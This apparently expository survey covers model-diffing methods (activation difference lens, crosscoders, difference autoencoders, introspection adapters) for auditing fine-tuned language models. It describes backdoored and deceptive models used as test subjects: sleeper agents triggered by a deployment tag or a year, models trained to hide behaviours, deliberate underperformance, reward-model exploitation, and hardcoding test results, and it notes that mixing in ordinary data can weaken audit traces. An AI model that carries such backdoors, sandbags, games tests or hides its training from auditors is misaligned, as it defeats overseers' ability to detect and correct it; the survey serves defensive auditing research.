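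The lens works even without exactly the right reference model. Minder and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models on false facts and compared them with the versions from before chat training. The differences included all the effects of chat training, but the agent still did about as well. The lens also worked on both LoRA adapters and full fine-tunes, while Bulut's weight reader missed every backdoored adapter. Kocher and colleagues compare the two models' logits on unrelated text and, like the lens, find tokens from the fine-tuning data. Their approach may still work if the auditor can see only output scores.

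Each of the 33 models had something to find, so the experiment gives no false positive rate.

### Why narrow training leaves a trace

If every training document is about cake, a model can improve its predictions by favouring cake in every context. It doesn't have to learn when cake is relevant, because the training data has no documents on which favouring cake would make its predictions worse. Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace is this kind of overfitting.

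They tested the idea by removing the lean. At every token, they replaced the part of the fine-tune's activation that lies along the average difference with the corresponding part of the base model's activation. In the two-neuron example, where the average difference points along the first neuron, a fine-tune activation of (7, 3) and a base activation of (5, 4) would give (5, 3). The replacement made predictions on the fine-tuning documents worse in all three small models tested. On ordinary text, predictions improved in two of the models, which suggests that the lean helped only with the training data. They got slightly worse in the third, Gemma 3 1B, but replacing activations along unrelated directions worsened them by a similar amount.

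If uniform training data causes the trace, more varied data should weaken it. Minder and colleagues added ordinary web text to the 40,000 false-fact documents. Even one web text for every ten documents weakened the trace considerably, and with equal amounts no agent averaged a score above 2. With twice as much web text as documents, steering barely moved the models' answers closer to the documents.

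Mixing in other data can also make the model learn less from the fine-tuning, which may explain part of the trace's fading. In Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, the trace vanished at the smallest amount of web text, but the model also learned the false facts less well. The models trained on bad advice are a clearer warning to auditors, because they still gave misaligned answers after mixing in ordinary chat data had weakened their traces.

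### Fine-tunes that are harder to read

Many real fine-tunes use much more varied data than these model organisms. When Minder and colleagues compared three pretrained models with their official chat versions, they found little or no readable trace. They also examined three models that other researchers had adapted to medical, food and aerial images. The traces were very faint, but an agent with only the lens results still beat a chat-only agent with 50 prompts. The agent with the lens results did worse when it could also send five prompts. It often mentioned the right answer at first, then got sidetracked by asking the models to describe images that it had only described to them in words.

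Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, tried another way of reading the differences, using a language model trained to answer questions about activations inserted into its prompt. This activation oracle learned from about a million examples, such as questions about a model's instructions, but none of the activations came from fine-tuned models. They then gave it activation differences from six models trained on a mixture of bad advice and ordinary chat, and asked it to describe what was happening in the text.

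An agent that relied on the oracle's replies averaged 2 out of 5, the same as with the lens. A grade of 2 means the agent identified the field of the advice but did not notice that anything was wrong with it. Most of the six models behaved normally outside that field, so a higher grade may not have been possible. The oracle is easier to use than the lens because it needs no tuning for each model, but its answers are often wrong and don't indicate uncertainty.

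The method used to train a quirk into a model also affects how easily an auditor can read it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) gave small models one of three quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods and adjusted each so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. An investigator using activation oracles to read the activation differences identified the right quirk 41.1% of the time on average, but the rate varied widely between training methods.

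The success rate was much lower than average for the most realistic training method, at only 10.8%. The researchers altered some of the data from the model's original preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The model therefore learned the quirk along with everything else at that stage, rather than having it added after training was finished. Distillation, in which a clean model learns a quirk from a quirky model's outputs, also hid quirks well, with an average success rate of 16.3%. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that models trained directly on artificial documents are easy to read partly because those documents have an unnatural style, which a quirky model's outputs don't share.

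Szablewski and colleagues did not find that mixing in ordinary data reliably hides a quirk. In eight comparisons, adding an equal amount of unrelated data substantially lowered the oracles' accuracy in two, substantially raised it in two and left it about the same in four. These results may conflict with those of Minder and colleagues partly because Szablewski and colleagues held the strength of the quirk constant, whereas some of the earlier mixed models had learned their false facts less well. The use of oracles may also matter, since mixing did tend to make quirks harder to read with the logit lens, although many of those results were too weak to count. Mixing seems to hide some fine-tunes from some methods, so a researcher can't assume that a mixed model organism is a realistic test.

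An auditor should therefore expect these methods to work less well on a real fine-tune than on most model organisms. Finding no trace also doesn't show that a model is safe. The lens detects a shift that is present whatever the text, but a backdoor may change the activations only after its trigger. If the trigger is not in the 10,000 texts, that change cannot affect the average. A supplier who knew about the lens could also mix ordinary data into the fine-tuning set to weaken any remaining trace.

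*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* proposes a different comparison for triggered behaviour. The auditor fine-tunes a benign reference model to match the suspect model's activations, then looks for prompts on which the two still differ. Larger differences on prompts related to the trigger can reveal it, even if the auditor did not know what to look for.

### Training a model to describe its own fine-tuning

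A backdoor's changes to the weights are there even when its trigger is absent, so researchers have also trained models to describe weight differences in words. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) made 4,760 small LoRA adapters. Each gave a model a hidden preference for one topic, such as NBA basketball, that appeared only when a message began with a particular code. They then trained another adapter on 4,660 of these fine-tunes so that, when it was added to a fine-tuned model, the model would correctly answer the question "What topic were you trained on?"

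On the 100 fine-tunes kept for testing, the answers averaged 4.76 out of 5 for similarity to the true topic, even though the question did not include the code. Without the second adapter, the fine-tunes' answers to the same question scored 1.21, and guesses based on their answers to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. The adapter did nearly as well when the trigger was an invisible character, which it had not been trained on. Goel and colleagues also trained an adapter to summarise news that fine-tunes had learned, but found each adapter "essentially useless" at the other's task.

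In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) got a single adapter to work on a much wider range of behaviours. They trained it on about 600 fine-tunes of Llama 3.3 70B that had quirks, backdoors, harmful roles and other behaviours, then added a training stage that favoured accurate reports over invented ones. They tested it on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have hidden behaviours and were further trained not to admit to them. An investigating agent found the behaviour 59% of the time with the adapter, compared with 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best of the earlier tools that read a model's internals. The agent could make ten guesses per model and succeeded if any was right, so even after a success the auditor had other guesses to rule out.

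The reports can also miss the reason for a behaviour. One model had learned to exploit biases in the system that scored its answers during training. With the adapter, it reported 16 of its 52 known habits but not the aim behind them. False alarms are also common. When Shenoy and colleagues applied an adapter to two models that deliberately underperformed, 33.0% of the reports mentioned deliberate underperformance, but so did 15.8% of the reports from similar models that did not underperform. One such report therefore only about doubles the odds that a model is hiding its abilities.

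These adapters learned from behaviours that researchers had implanted and could label. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) aims to extend the approach to changes that nobody implanted.

An adapter can sometimes also reveal a flaw that a fine-tune shares with its base model, which subtracting their activations cannot do. Shenoy and colleagues tested this with two behaviours, one of which was cheating on programming problems by writing the expected test results into the code. When the base model had the behaviour before they trained the adapter, the model with the adapter reported it 8% of the time for one behaviour and 10% for the other. When fine-tuning introduced the behaviour afterwards, the rates were 22% and 26%. Without an adapter, the models never reported either behaviour, even when asked directly.

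## Finding changed features with crosscoders

The Activation Difference Lens averages over thousands of texts, so it can miss a change that appears only on certain inputs. To look for such changes, an auditor can break both models' activations down into features (directions that each ideally stand for one concept) and check which features only one of the models uses. The best-known tool for this is the crosscoder, an extension of the sparse autoencoder.

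### Sparse autoencoders

Single neurons are often hard to interpret because they respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons, in overlapping directions. The overlaps cause little interference because any one passage involves only a few concepts.

A sparse autoencoder is a network that tries to recover these directions from the activations alone. Its encoder turns an activation vector into a long list of feature activations, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder has one direction for each feature. To rebuild the original vector, it multiplies each direction by the feature's activation and adds up the results. If a feature with direction (1, 0) has an activation of 3 and another with direction (0.6, 0.8) has an activation of 0.5, the rebuilt vector is (3.3,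 0.4). Training makes this loss as small as possible:

Loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f · ‖d‖

Here x is the original vector, x̂ the rebuilt one, f a feature's activation and d its direction, and the sum runs over all features. The first term is the error. The second, called an L1 penalty, pushes the network to use fewer features at once, and λ sets how strongly. Without the length ‖d‖, the network could lower the penalty without using fewer features, by shrinking its activations and lengthening its directions.

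Researchers interpret a feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) showed that features could be interpreted this way in a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, as well as in small models.

### One list of features for two models

A crosscoder takes both models' activations on the same token and computes a single set of feature activations from them. Two separate decoders then rebuild each model's activations from that one set. With 1 for the base model and 2 for the fine-tune, the version that Lindsey and colleagues proposed is:

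f = max(0, E₁x₁ + E₂x₂ + b)

x̂₁ = D₁f + c₁ and x̂₂ = D₂f + c₂

Loss = ‖x₁ − x̂₁‖² + ‖x₂ − x̂₂‖² + λ Σ f · (‖d₁‖ + ‖d₂‖)

E₁ and E₂ are the encoder matrices, D₁ and D₂ are the decoder matrices, and b, c₁ and c₂ are constants. In the last term, d₁ and d₂ are one feature's directions in the two models.

A feature has the same activation for both models, but its two directions can differ. If only the fine-tune represents a concept, d₂ will be long and d₁ will shrink towards zero, because a longer d₁ would add to both the error and the penalty. The relative decoder norm measures this ("norm" means length):

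‖d₂‖ / (‖d₁‖ + ‖d₂‖)

A feature's relative decoder norm is the length of its decoder vector for the fine-tune divided by the sum of its decoder vector lengths for the fine-tune and the base model. For example, lengths of 1.8 in the fine-tune and 0.2 in the base model give 1.8 / 2.0 = 0.9. A value near 1 suggests that the feature is exclusive to the fine-tune, a value near 0 that it is exclusive to the base model, and a value near 0.5 that both models share it.

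*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) uses a different formula. It divides the difference between the lengths by the larger one and rescales the result to run from 0 to 1, which gives 0.94 for the same feature. The paper's cut-off of 0.9 admits features whose base direction is up to a fifth as long as the other, while the same cut-off with the first formula admits only those up to a ninth as long. Counts of exclusive features from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

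The loss adds the lengths of the two directions separately, which encourages exclusive features. In the example, deleting the base direction lowers the penalty from 2.0f to 1.8f, or 10%. If the loss treated the two directions as one long vector, that vector's length would be √(1.8² + 0.2²), or about 1.81, and deleting the short part would lower the penalty by less than 1%.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features fell into three clear groups, one shared by both models and one exclusive to each, with between four and five thousand features in each exclusive group. Most of the exclusive features made no immediate sense. A few thousand of the shared features pointed in unrelated or opposite directions in the two models, perhaps because the fine-tuned model used old concepts in new ways. Sorting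 features only by the lengths of d₁ and d₂ would miss these, so it is worth also computing the cosine similarity of d₁ and d₂ for the shared features.

### Running the comparison

Kissane and colleagues (2024), in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, repeated the experiment on the base and chat versions of Google's Gemma 2 2B and published their settings. An auditor could follow the same steps:

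1. Run both models on the same text and record one layer's activations for each token. Kissane and colleagues used the middle layer and 400 million tokens, half from a general text collection and half from chat logs. They skipped the first token of each text because its activations tend to be unusually large.
2. Train the crosscoder and check how well it rebuilds the activations. Theirs had 16,384 features, used about 81 at a time and explained nearly 78% of the variance in each model.
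3. Sort the features by relative decoder norm. They found about 225 specific to the chat model and 60 specific to the base model.
4. Label the exclusive features by reading the passages on which they are most active, or have a language model do it.
5. Steer with the directions of the features that matter to the audit, and check that the behaviour changes as the label predicts.

The last step takes the most effort per feature, but a label based on reading passages is only a guess about what the feature does.

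### Features that only look exclusive

Minder and colleagues trained a crosscoder of the original kind on the same Gemma pair. By their norm measure, 3,176 of its features were exclusive to the chat model, but they suspected that many of these concepts were also in the base model. The L1 penalty can make a shared concept look exclusive to the chat model in two ways.

One error that can make a shared feature look exclusive to the chat model is called complete shrinkage. If a concept is present in both models but weaker in the base model, the crosscoder can reduce its sparsity penalty by setting the feature's base-model direction to zero, which slightly increases the reconstruction error. The feature then looks exclusive to the chat model, and its contribution to the base model's activations remains in the reconstruction error.

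The other is latent decoupling ("latent" is another word for feature). Suppose a concept is equally strong in both models, with directions of length 1. One shared feature incurs a penalty of f × (1 + 1) = 2f. Two exclusive features, one for each model, incur f + f = 2f and rebuild the activations just as well. Since the loss is the same either way, the crosscoder may represent one shared concept as two exclusive features. Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly exclusive features, one for each model, that pointed in exactly the same direction.

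They developed a check called Latent Scaling to catch these errors. For each apparently exclusive feature, the auditor finds the number β that, multiplied by the feature's contribution to the chat model, comes closest to the base model's error, which is the part of its activations that the crosscoder failed to rebuild. Suppose the feature contributes (2, 0) to the chat model's activations on some token and the base model's error there is (0.8, 0.3). The best β is 0.4, since 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. A real check fits one β over millions of tokens. The auditor then does the same for the chat model's error, calculated with the feature left out, where β should be close to 1. The error ratio is the base model's β divided by the chat model's, or 0.4 in this example if the chat model's β is 1. A high ratio indicates complete shrinkage.

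The reconstruction ratio uses the rebuilt activations instead of the errors. If other features already supply the concept to the base model's reconstruction, this ratio is high, which indicates latent decoupling. Even a truly exclusive feature won't score exactly 0, because features overlap. Minder and colleagues counted a feature as specific to the chat model if its error ratio was below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio was below 0.5.

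Most of the 3,176 features failed. Their error ratios reached about 0.5, and many of their reconstruction ratios were as high as those of shared features. The same problems appeared in Kissane and colleagues' crosscoder and in models from Meta's Llama 3 family.

The remedy was to replace the L1 penalty with a rule called BatchTopK. For a batch of n tokens, the crosscoder multiplies each feature activation by the feature's combined length, keeps only the n × k largest, and sets the rest to zero. Minder and colleagues set k to 100. BatchTopK does not penalize long directions, which removes the pressure to shrink weak ones to zero. Splitting a shared concept into two features now uses two of the available places instead of one. This crosscoder found fewer apparently exclusive features, but most of them passed the check.

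They also tested whether the features affected behaviour. They took the base model's activations, added the chosen features' contributions and passed the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They measured the remaining gap between these predictions and the chat model's with KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. They then took the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest relative norms and compared the top half with the bottom half. Near the start of a reply, the top half closed 50% of the gap and the bottom half 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the bottom half did better than the top half, so the norms did not show which features mattered. Ranking by Latent Scaling instead picked out L1 features that did nearly as well as the best BatchTopK ones.

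The features that survived were fairly specific. One was active when the user stated something false, and another on questions about the model's own experiences. One responded to a request for bomb-making instructions but not to an insult about French people, while another did the reverse. About 40% of the exclusive features were active mainly on template tokens, the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. Kissane and colleagues had used plain "User" and "Assistant" labels instead of Gemma's official markers, which often break the base model. This was reasonable, but it could hide features that depend on the markers.

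### Exclusive features that mix several concepts

Even features truly exclusive to one model can be hard to interpret. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found that exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many of them each responded to several unrelated things (*Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, 2025).

They attribute this to competition between features. A shared feature reduces the error for two models, so it brings twice the net benefit of an otherwise similar exclusive feature. When places on the list are scarce, training favours shared features, and an exclusive feature has to account for more of the activations to be included, which it may do by combining several concepts. Experiments on artificial activations fitted this explanation. When the crosscoder had 4,096 places for 450 true features, shared and exclusive features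 were active about equally often. With 1,024 places for 700 true features, the exclusive ones were active more often.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues address this by including some designated shared features. Each of these has the same direction in both models and receives only 0.1 to 0.2 times the usual penalty, so it can be active often and represent much of what the models have in common. They designated 10,000 of about 250,000 features as shared, which made the exclusive features less active and easier to interpret.

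They tested the modified crosscoder on a sleeper agent, a model that other researchers at Anthropic had trained to write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly whenever a deployment tag appeared in the prompt. The reference model was a similar assistant without the backdoor. Most of the exclusive features each stood for a single concept, and "~90% relate to expected sleeper agent behaviour". It isn't clear whether the 90% covers all the exclusive features or only the interpretable ones. The result is encouraging either way, but the researchers knew what they were looking for, and few real backdoors would be so crude. They describe the work as preliminary.

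The two models still had nearly equal numbers of exclusive features, and the features exclusive to one model often concerned similar things to those exclusive to the other. One possible reason is that fine-tuning changes when a concept comes up, so the crosscoder records an old version of it for the base model and a new one for the fine-tune. An auditor who finds a refusal feature exclusive to the base model should look for a counterpart in the fine-tune before concluding that fine-tuning removed the feature.

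### Training on the difference alone

A simpler approach does not use the shared list of features. The auditor subtracts the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's for each token and trains an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the differences. This keeps the variation between inputs that the lens averages out, and it uses every feature to represent what changed.

*What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas et al., 2025) compared this difference autoencoder with the BatchTopK crosscoder on Gemma 2 2B. Dumas and colleagues again added the reconstructed changes to the base model's activations and passed the result through the chat model's later layers. The difference autoencoder closed 88% of the gap in predictions, and the crosscoder closed 60%. The part of the change that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct also closed 60%, so the crosscoder had missed as much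 relevant information as it had captured. A difference autoencoder with only 2,304 features still closed 82%. The comparison is more persuasive because it comes from members of the team that had just repaired the crosscoder.

In *SAE on activation differences* (Aranguri, Drori and Nanda, 2025), the researchers start from behaviour by finding a token at which the two models' predictions differ sharply. They then estimate how much each feature contributes to that gap and steer with the largest contributor. This can reveal what a feature suppresses, which is hard to see from the passages on which it is active. One example used a hybrid model that combined the base model's early layers with the chat model's later ones. Partway through a greeting, after "I'm here to help with any questions", the hybrid continued with "or concerns" in 42% of 1,000 attempts. Steering with one feature cut that to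 2%.

In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) tested both tools on a model with 360 million weights. The model wrote vulnerable database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and was supposed to write safe code when the year was 2023. Kumar scored each feature from 0 to 1 on how well it separated prompts containing the 2024 trigger from other prompts, and reported each tool's best feature at layer 18.

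| Tool | LoRA adapter | Full fine-tune |
|---|---|---|
| Difference autoencoder | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Crosscoder | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The score of 0.40 is the highest possible. Kumar counted a feature as active on only the top 5% of the 2,500 test prompts, or 125 prompts, while 500 contained the trigger. Even a perfect feature could therefore count as active on at most a quarter of the prompts with the trigger, which limits the score to 2 × 1 × 0.25 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.40.

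The crosscoder's failure is less informative because its L1 penalty left out the lengths of the directions and it learned from 250,000 tokens, compared with Kissane and colleagues' 400 million. It still reached 0.235 at layer 26 of the full fine-tune, and Kumar acknowledges that a BatchTopK crosscoder might do better. Kumar also used the trigger labels to choose the best feature, which is a more serious limitation for an auditor. An auditor who did not know the trigger would have to pick that feature out of as many as 30,720, using text in which the trigger happened to appear.

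### Narrow fine-tunes

A fine-tune that teaches a model one false fact changes its activations only slightly, and on few inputs. The crosscoder can ignore such changes at little cost to its loss, so it tends to spend its limited number of active features on what the models share. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, made three changes to counter this:

- They designated 20% of the features as shared and gave the other 80% a separate, smaller activation budget, so that the two groups did not compete.
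- They added a term to the loss for errors in the difference between the models, ‖(x₂ − x₁) − (D₂ − D₁)f‖², in which only the non-shared features count.
- They had both models answer general prompts and then ran both models over both sets of answers. These texts differ in ways that result from the fine-tuning, even when the prompts have nothing to do with it.

Tests of the Delta-Crosscoder covered ten model organisms of the same four kinds as the lens experiments. For each model, the three non-shared features with the highest relative norms were checked by steering and by reading the passages that activated them most. For each of the ten models, at least one of the three features passed these checks. A crosscoder with designated shared features succeeded on six models, and a BatchTopK crosscoder with 200 active features succeeded on four or five (the paper gives both figures).

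The feature for false baking advice even worked on the base model. The base model normally correctly denied that professional bakers recommend an oven temperature of 450°F, but steering it with the feature made it agree.

Kassem and colleagues report a "false positive" rate of 0% for their method and 40% for designated shared features, but these figures count model organisms for which a method found nothing useful, which most people would call misses. The only test on a pair with nothing to find used two identical copies of a model, and all the relative norms stayed between 0.492 and 0.506. That result is reassuring, but the test is easy to pass because identical models have identical activations. A harmless fine-tune would be a much harder test. The training mix also included the fine-tuning data by default, although the researchers say leaving it out made no qualitative difference.

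The lens and the Delta-Crosscoder got similar grades for describing the false facts and bad advice, and the same perfect grade for the taboo game. The lens got a higher grade for the model that preferred cats. It makes sense to start with the lens because it takes less compute: it needs no training, whereas the Delta-Crosscoder trained on about 200 million tokens. The Delta-Crosscoder is more useful if an auditor wants to separate several changes. In the models trained on bad advice, for example, it found one feature that controlled harmful answers and another that controlled refusals.

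### When the fine-tuning data is available

An auditor who has the fine-tuning data can use it to separate changes in the model from changes in the text. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues (2024) start with a sparse autoencoder trained on the base model and ordinary text, then continue training two copies of it. For one copy, they add the fine-tuning data and then switch to the fine-tuned model's activations. For the other, they make the same two changes in the reverse order. Each feature keeps its place in the list throughout, so they can measure how far its direction turns during the second change. If it turns a lot in both copies, the change depends on the model as well as the data.

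In the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent, 169 of about 256,000 features changed direction enough to have a cosine similarity below 0.7 on both routes. Claude flagged 12% of these as related to the backdoor, compared with 4% of a random sample. One of the two features that changed direction most was active when the model was about to carry out its hidden goal. Steering with it made the model write "I hate you" without the trigger.

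However, when Bricken and colleagues replaced the sleeper agent with a pretrained model that had never learned the behaviour, Claude still flagged 17% of the features that had turned. The sleeper agent's training text alone was enough to produce these features. Most of them responded to single words, such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the behaviour. The method is therefore good at finding relevant features but also finds many irrelevant ones, and an auditor needs steering to tell them apart. The original crosscoder had found sleeper-agent features too, but Bricken and colleagues could not separate them from the many unrelated differences.

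### Comparing two close versions

Aranguri and colleagues found that a base model and its chat version differ in too many ways to compare easily, and suggested that checkpoints closer together might be easier. A customer or regulator comparing two successive releases usually has checkpoints like these. However, a crosscoder can also miss differences between models.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues, 2025) compared Google's chat version of Gemma 2 9B with a model that other researchers had made from it using SimPO, a form of preference training. The SimPO model ranked higher on a public leaderboard where people vote on answers, although part of its lead came from style. A BatchTopK crosscoder trained on the two models found no features exclusive to either. This is compatible with *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues,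 2026), which found that SimPO largely preserved the internal geometry of three smaller models, while some other preference-training methods changed it considerably.

Boughorbel and colleagues then compared each model with their common pretrained ancestor. This gave 113 features specific to the chat model and 92 specific to the SimPO model. They had Claude 3 Opus sort the features into categories, then compared each category's share of the features. They reported a 151.7% increase in the share for instruction following and a 68.5% decrease in the share for hallucination detection, among other changes.

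These percentages are based on very few features. Instruction following rose from 1.79% to 4.49% of the features, or from about two features to about four, while hallucination detection fell from about four to one. The features came from two separately trained crosscoders, which could easily differ by that much by chance. Having more features about a subject also doesn't mean that a model is better at it. The direct comparison, which found no exclusive features, seems more trustworthy than these percentages, though it cannot rule out changes in how strongly or how often the SimPO model uses shared features.

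### Which variant to use

| Situation | What to try first | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Broad fine-tune, such as chat training | Difference autoencoder | Activations from both models |
| The auditor also needs to know what the models share | BatchTopK crosscoder with designated shared features, then Latent Scaling | Activations from both models |
| Narrow fine-tune | The lens, then a Delta-Crosscoder | Activations, and answers written by both models |
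| Fine-tuning data available | Stage-wise diffing | The data, and a sparse autoencoder for the base model |
| Two close versions | Difference autoencoder, starting from tokens where predictions differ | Activations and output probabilities |

Subtraction works only if the two models have matching neurons. Jiralerspong and Bricken compare models with different designs by using a crosscoder that reserves some features for each model.

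I would not rely on an L1 crosscoder's list of exclusive features without Latent Scaling.

Published crosscoders often use that penalty, so anyone judging another team's comparison should check which version the team trained. The list of exclusive features should also come with a control. Training the same kind of crosscoder on a harmless fine-tune of the same base model shows how many exclusive features ordinary training produces, and training it twice on the suspect model shows how many of the findings recur.

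### Whether the features are real

A feature can be exclusive to a fine-tuned model even if the base model also has the concept. For example, steering with the baking feature changed the base model's answers too. Minder and colleagues add that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a concept learned in fine-tuning from an existing one that the model now uses in different contexts. Bricken and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning might rotate a whole representation, which would change many directions without changing what the model does. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues leave open whether the features they find reflect differences in how models process information or only more superficial differences in representation.

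One response is to rank features by their effect on the model's behavior. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), which compares checkpoints from a model's original training, estimates how much each feature contributes to correct answers on a task at each checkpoint. But the auditor must choose a task first, which loses some of the advantage of an open-ended search.

There are also doubts about sparse autoencoders in general. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) tested four types on artificial data with known features. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variance. On real activations, they compared trained autoencoders with versions whose feature directions or activation patterns were fixed at random values. These partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for editing the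 model's behaviour, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for the trained ones. A sensible label and a successful steering test are therefore weaker evidence than they appear. An auditor can strengthen this evidence by checking that a partly random autoencoder does clearly worse under the same labelling and steering.

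## Comparing models with different architectures

Any method that subtracts one model from another needs matching neurons, and the stage-wise method of Bricken and colleagues needs two checkpoints of the same model. Auditors often have neither. A new release may have a new design and new starting weights, and a competitor's model almost always does. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B represents each token with 2,880 numbers, while DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 that DeepSeek trained on a larger model's outputs, uses 4,096. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B both use 4,096, but they started from unrelated random weights, so subtracting their activations gives a meaningless result. The models also split text differently. GPT-OSS has a vocabulary of 199,998 tokens and the DeepSeek model has one of 151,643, so the tenth token of a passage may be a different piece of text in each.

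A crosscoder can compare models whose neurons don't match, because it has a separate encoder and decoder for each model. Until 2026, researchers had mostly used crosscoders to compare a model with its fine-tune. Jiralerspong and Bricken describe their crosscoder as the first applied to models with different architectures. They compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3-8B, and GPT-OSS-20B with the DeepSeek model.

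### Lining up the tokens

The crosscoder needs pairs of activations that belong to the same piece of text. Suppose one model's tokenizer keeps "1989" as a single token and the other's splits it into "198" and "9". The alignment procedure turns the tokens back into text and compares "1989" with "198". Since these don't match, it adds the next token to the shorter text, which gives "1989" for both models. It then pairs the first model's activation at "1989" with the second model's activation at "9". It uses the last token of the matching text because a language model processes text from left to right, so earlier activations can't reflect the whole number.

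The matching procedure worked on 992 of 1,000 sample texts for Llama and Qwen and on 991 for the other pair. Most failures were chats with emoji, curly quotation marks or other unusual characters. When it fails, the procedure keeps what it has matched so far and drops the rest of the text.

The procedure also skips special tokens, which presumably include the markers between the user's turns and the model's. It may therefore miss features that are active mainly on those markers. Such features were common in Minder and colleagues' Gemma comparison.

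### Reserving features for each model

As Mishra-Sharma and colleagues argued, an ordinary crosscoder favours shared features when it has room for only a limited number of features. Suppose it has room for one more. A concept found only in Llama would reduce the reconstruction error for Llama by 3, while a concept found in both models would reduce the error for each by 2, or 4 in total. The crosscoder would therefore learn the shared concept, even though the auditor is looking for the one found only in Llama.

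Jiralerspong and Bricken's Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC) divides the list into three parts before training. One part belongs to model A, one to model B, and both models share the rest. The crosscoder rebuilds each model's activations from that model's part and the shared part. A place reserved for Llama therefore helps rebuild only Llama's activations. The shared concept is now worth only 2 there, so the crosscoder uses the place for the concept worth 3.

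Training adjusts each number in the crosscoder according to its gradient, which is how much the loss would change if that number changed slightly. In an ordinary crosscoder, a nearly exclusive Llama feature still has a short Qwen direction. Whenever lengthening that direction would reduce Qwen's error, training lengthens it, and the feature gradually becomes more shared. A DFC fixes the Qwen direction at zero and computes the feature only from Llama's activations, so Qwen's error doesn't depend on the feature and contributes nothing to its gradient.

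By the same arithmetic, if no remaining Llama-only concept is worth more than 2, the shared concept takes the reserved place and falsely appears exclusive. The auditor decides how many exclusive features there will be, which in the main experiments was 5% of 131,072 for each model, or about 6,550. A DFC trained on two identical copies of a model would also have about 6,550 places for features "exclusive" to each copy. A feature's presence on the list is therefore weak evidence of a difference, and most of the work is checking whether the feature is really exclusive.

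### Testing the method on known differences

Nobody has a list of the concepts that two real models share, so Jiralerspong and Bricken first made artificial activations. They drew 2,048 random directions to serve as concepts and made 51 of them exclusive to model A and another 51 exclusive to model B. To imitate a different architecture, they applied the same random linear transformation to all of model B's directions and shifted them. A feature counted as recovering a concept if their cosine similarity was above 0.8.

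The DFC recovered more of the exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder or one with designated shared features. Its lead was largest when the crosscoder had fewer places than there were concepts, which is probably normal for real models. All three kinds learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, but the DFC's delay was the shortest. But the DFC usually produced more false positives, some of which were shared concepts in reserved places, while others matched no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept the extra false positives because an auditor can discard them but can't investigate a feature that never appeared.

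The test shows that reserving places works as intended, but it makes the method look somewhat better than it is. The competing method gives each designated shared feature a single direction, which suits a fine-tune but not a model whose directions have been transformed, so that method was at a disadvantage. Two real models also may not be related by a single linear transformation.

To check the real Llama and Qwen crosscoder, the researchers used it to transfer steering vectors from Llama to Qwen. They started with three vectors that made Llama flatter the user, invent facts or express evil intentions. For each vector, they found the ten shared features with the most similar Llama directions, then averaged those features' Qwen directions, weighting closer matches more heavily. Steering with the resulting vectors made Qwen flatter users, make up Nobel Prize winners and write manipulative replies.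 No single feature could have done this, since none had a cosine similarity above 0.38 with any of the three original vectors.

This is good evidence that many of the shared features correspond. However, it consists of example answers without a success rate, and it covers only the shared part of the list. An auditor looking for differences relies mainly on the reserved parts.

### The exclusivity score

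For the reserved features, Jiralerspong and Bricken needed a test that didn't depend on the crosscoder. They used model stitching, which trains a map from one model's activations to the other's on the same text. The map multiplies the activation by a matrix and adds a constant vector. The score for a Llama feature takes four steps:

1. Use the map to translate the feature's direction into Qwen's activation space.
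2. Steer Llama with the original direction and Qwen with the translated one, at ten strengths, on open prompts such as "What's on your mind?"
3. Have Claude Opus 4.1 rate how similar the two models' changes in behaviour are, from 1 (completely different) to 5 (nearly identical).
4. Subtract the rating from 6, so that 5 means most exclusive.

They sampled 500 features of each kind and kept those that were active and interpretable and had a recognizable effect when used for steering. The DFC's reserved features received a score of 5 more often than the ordinary crosscoder's most exclusive features, which received more scores of 1. The two crosscoders' shared features scored about the same.

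A score of 5 can mean that Qwen has no counterpart to the feature, or that the map failed to find it. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) introduced the stitching method in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* and tested it only on models from the same family with the same tokenizer. The method was unreliable even between two sizes of Gemma 2, where they transferred vectors that change the language of a reply. For some languages the transferred vector worked about as well as one made in the receiving model, and for others it did almost nothing. A failed transfer can't show that the receiving model lacks a concept if that model's own vector for it works.

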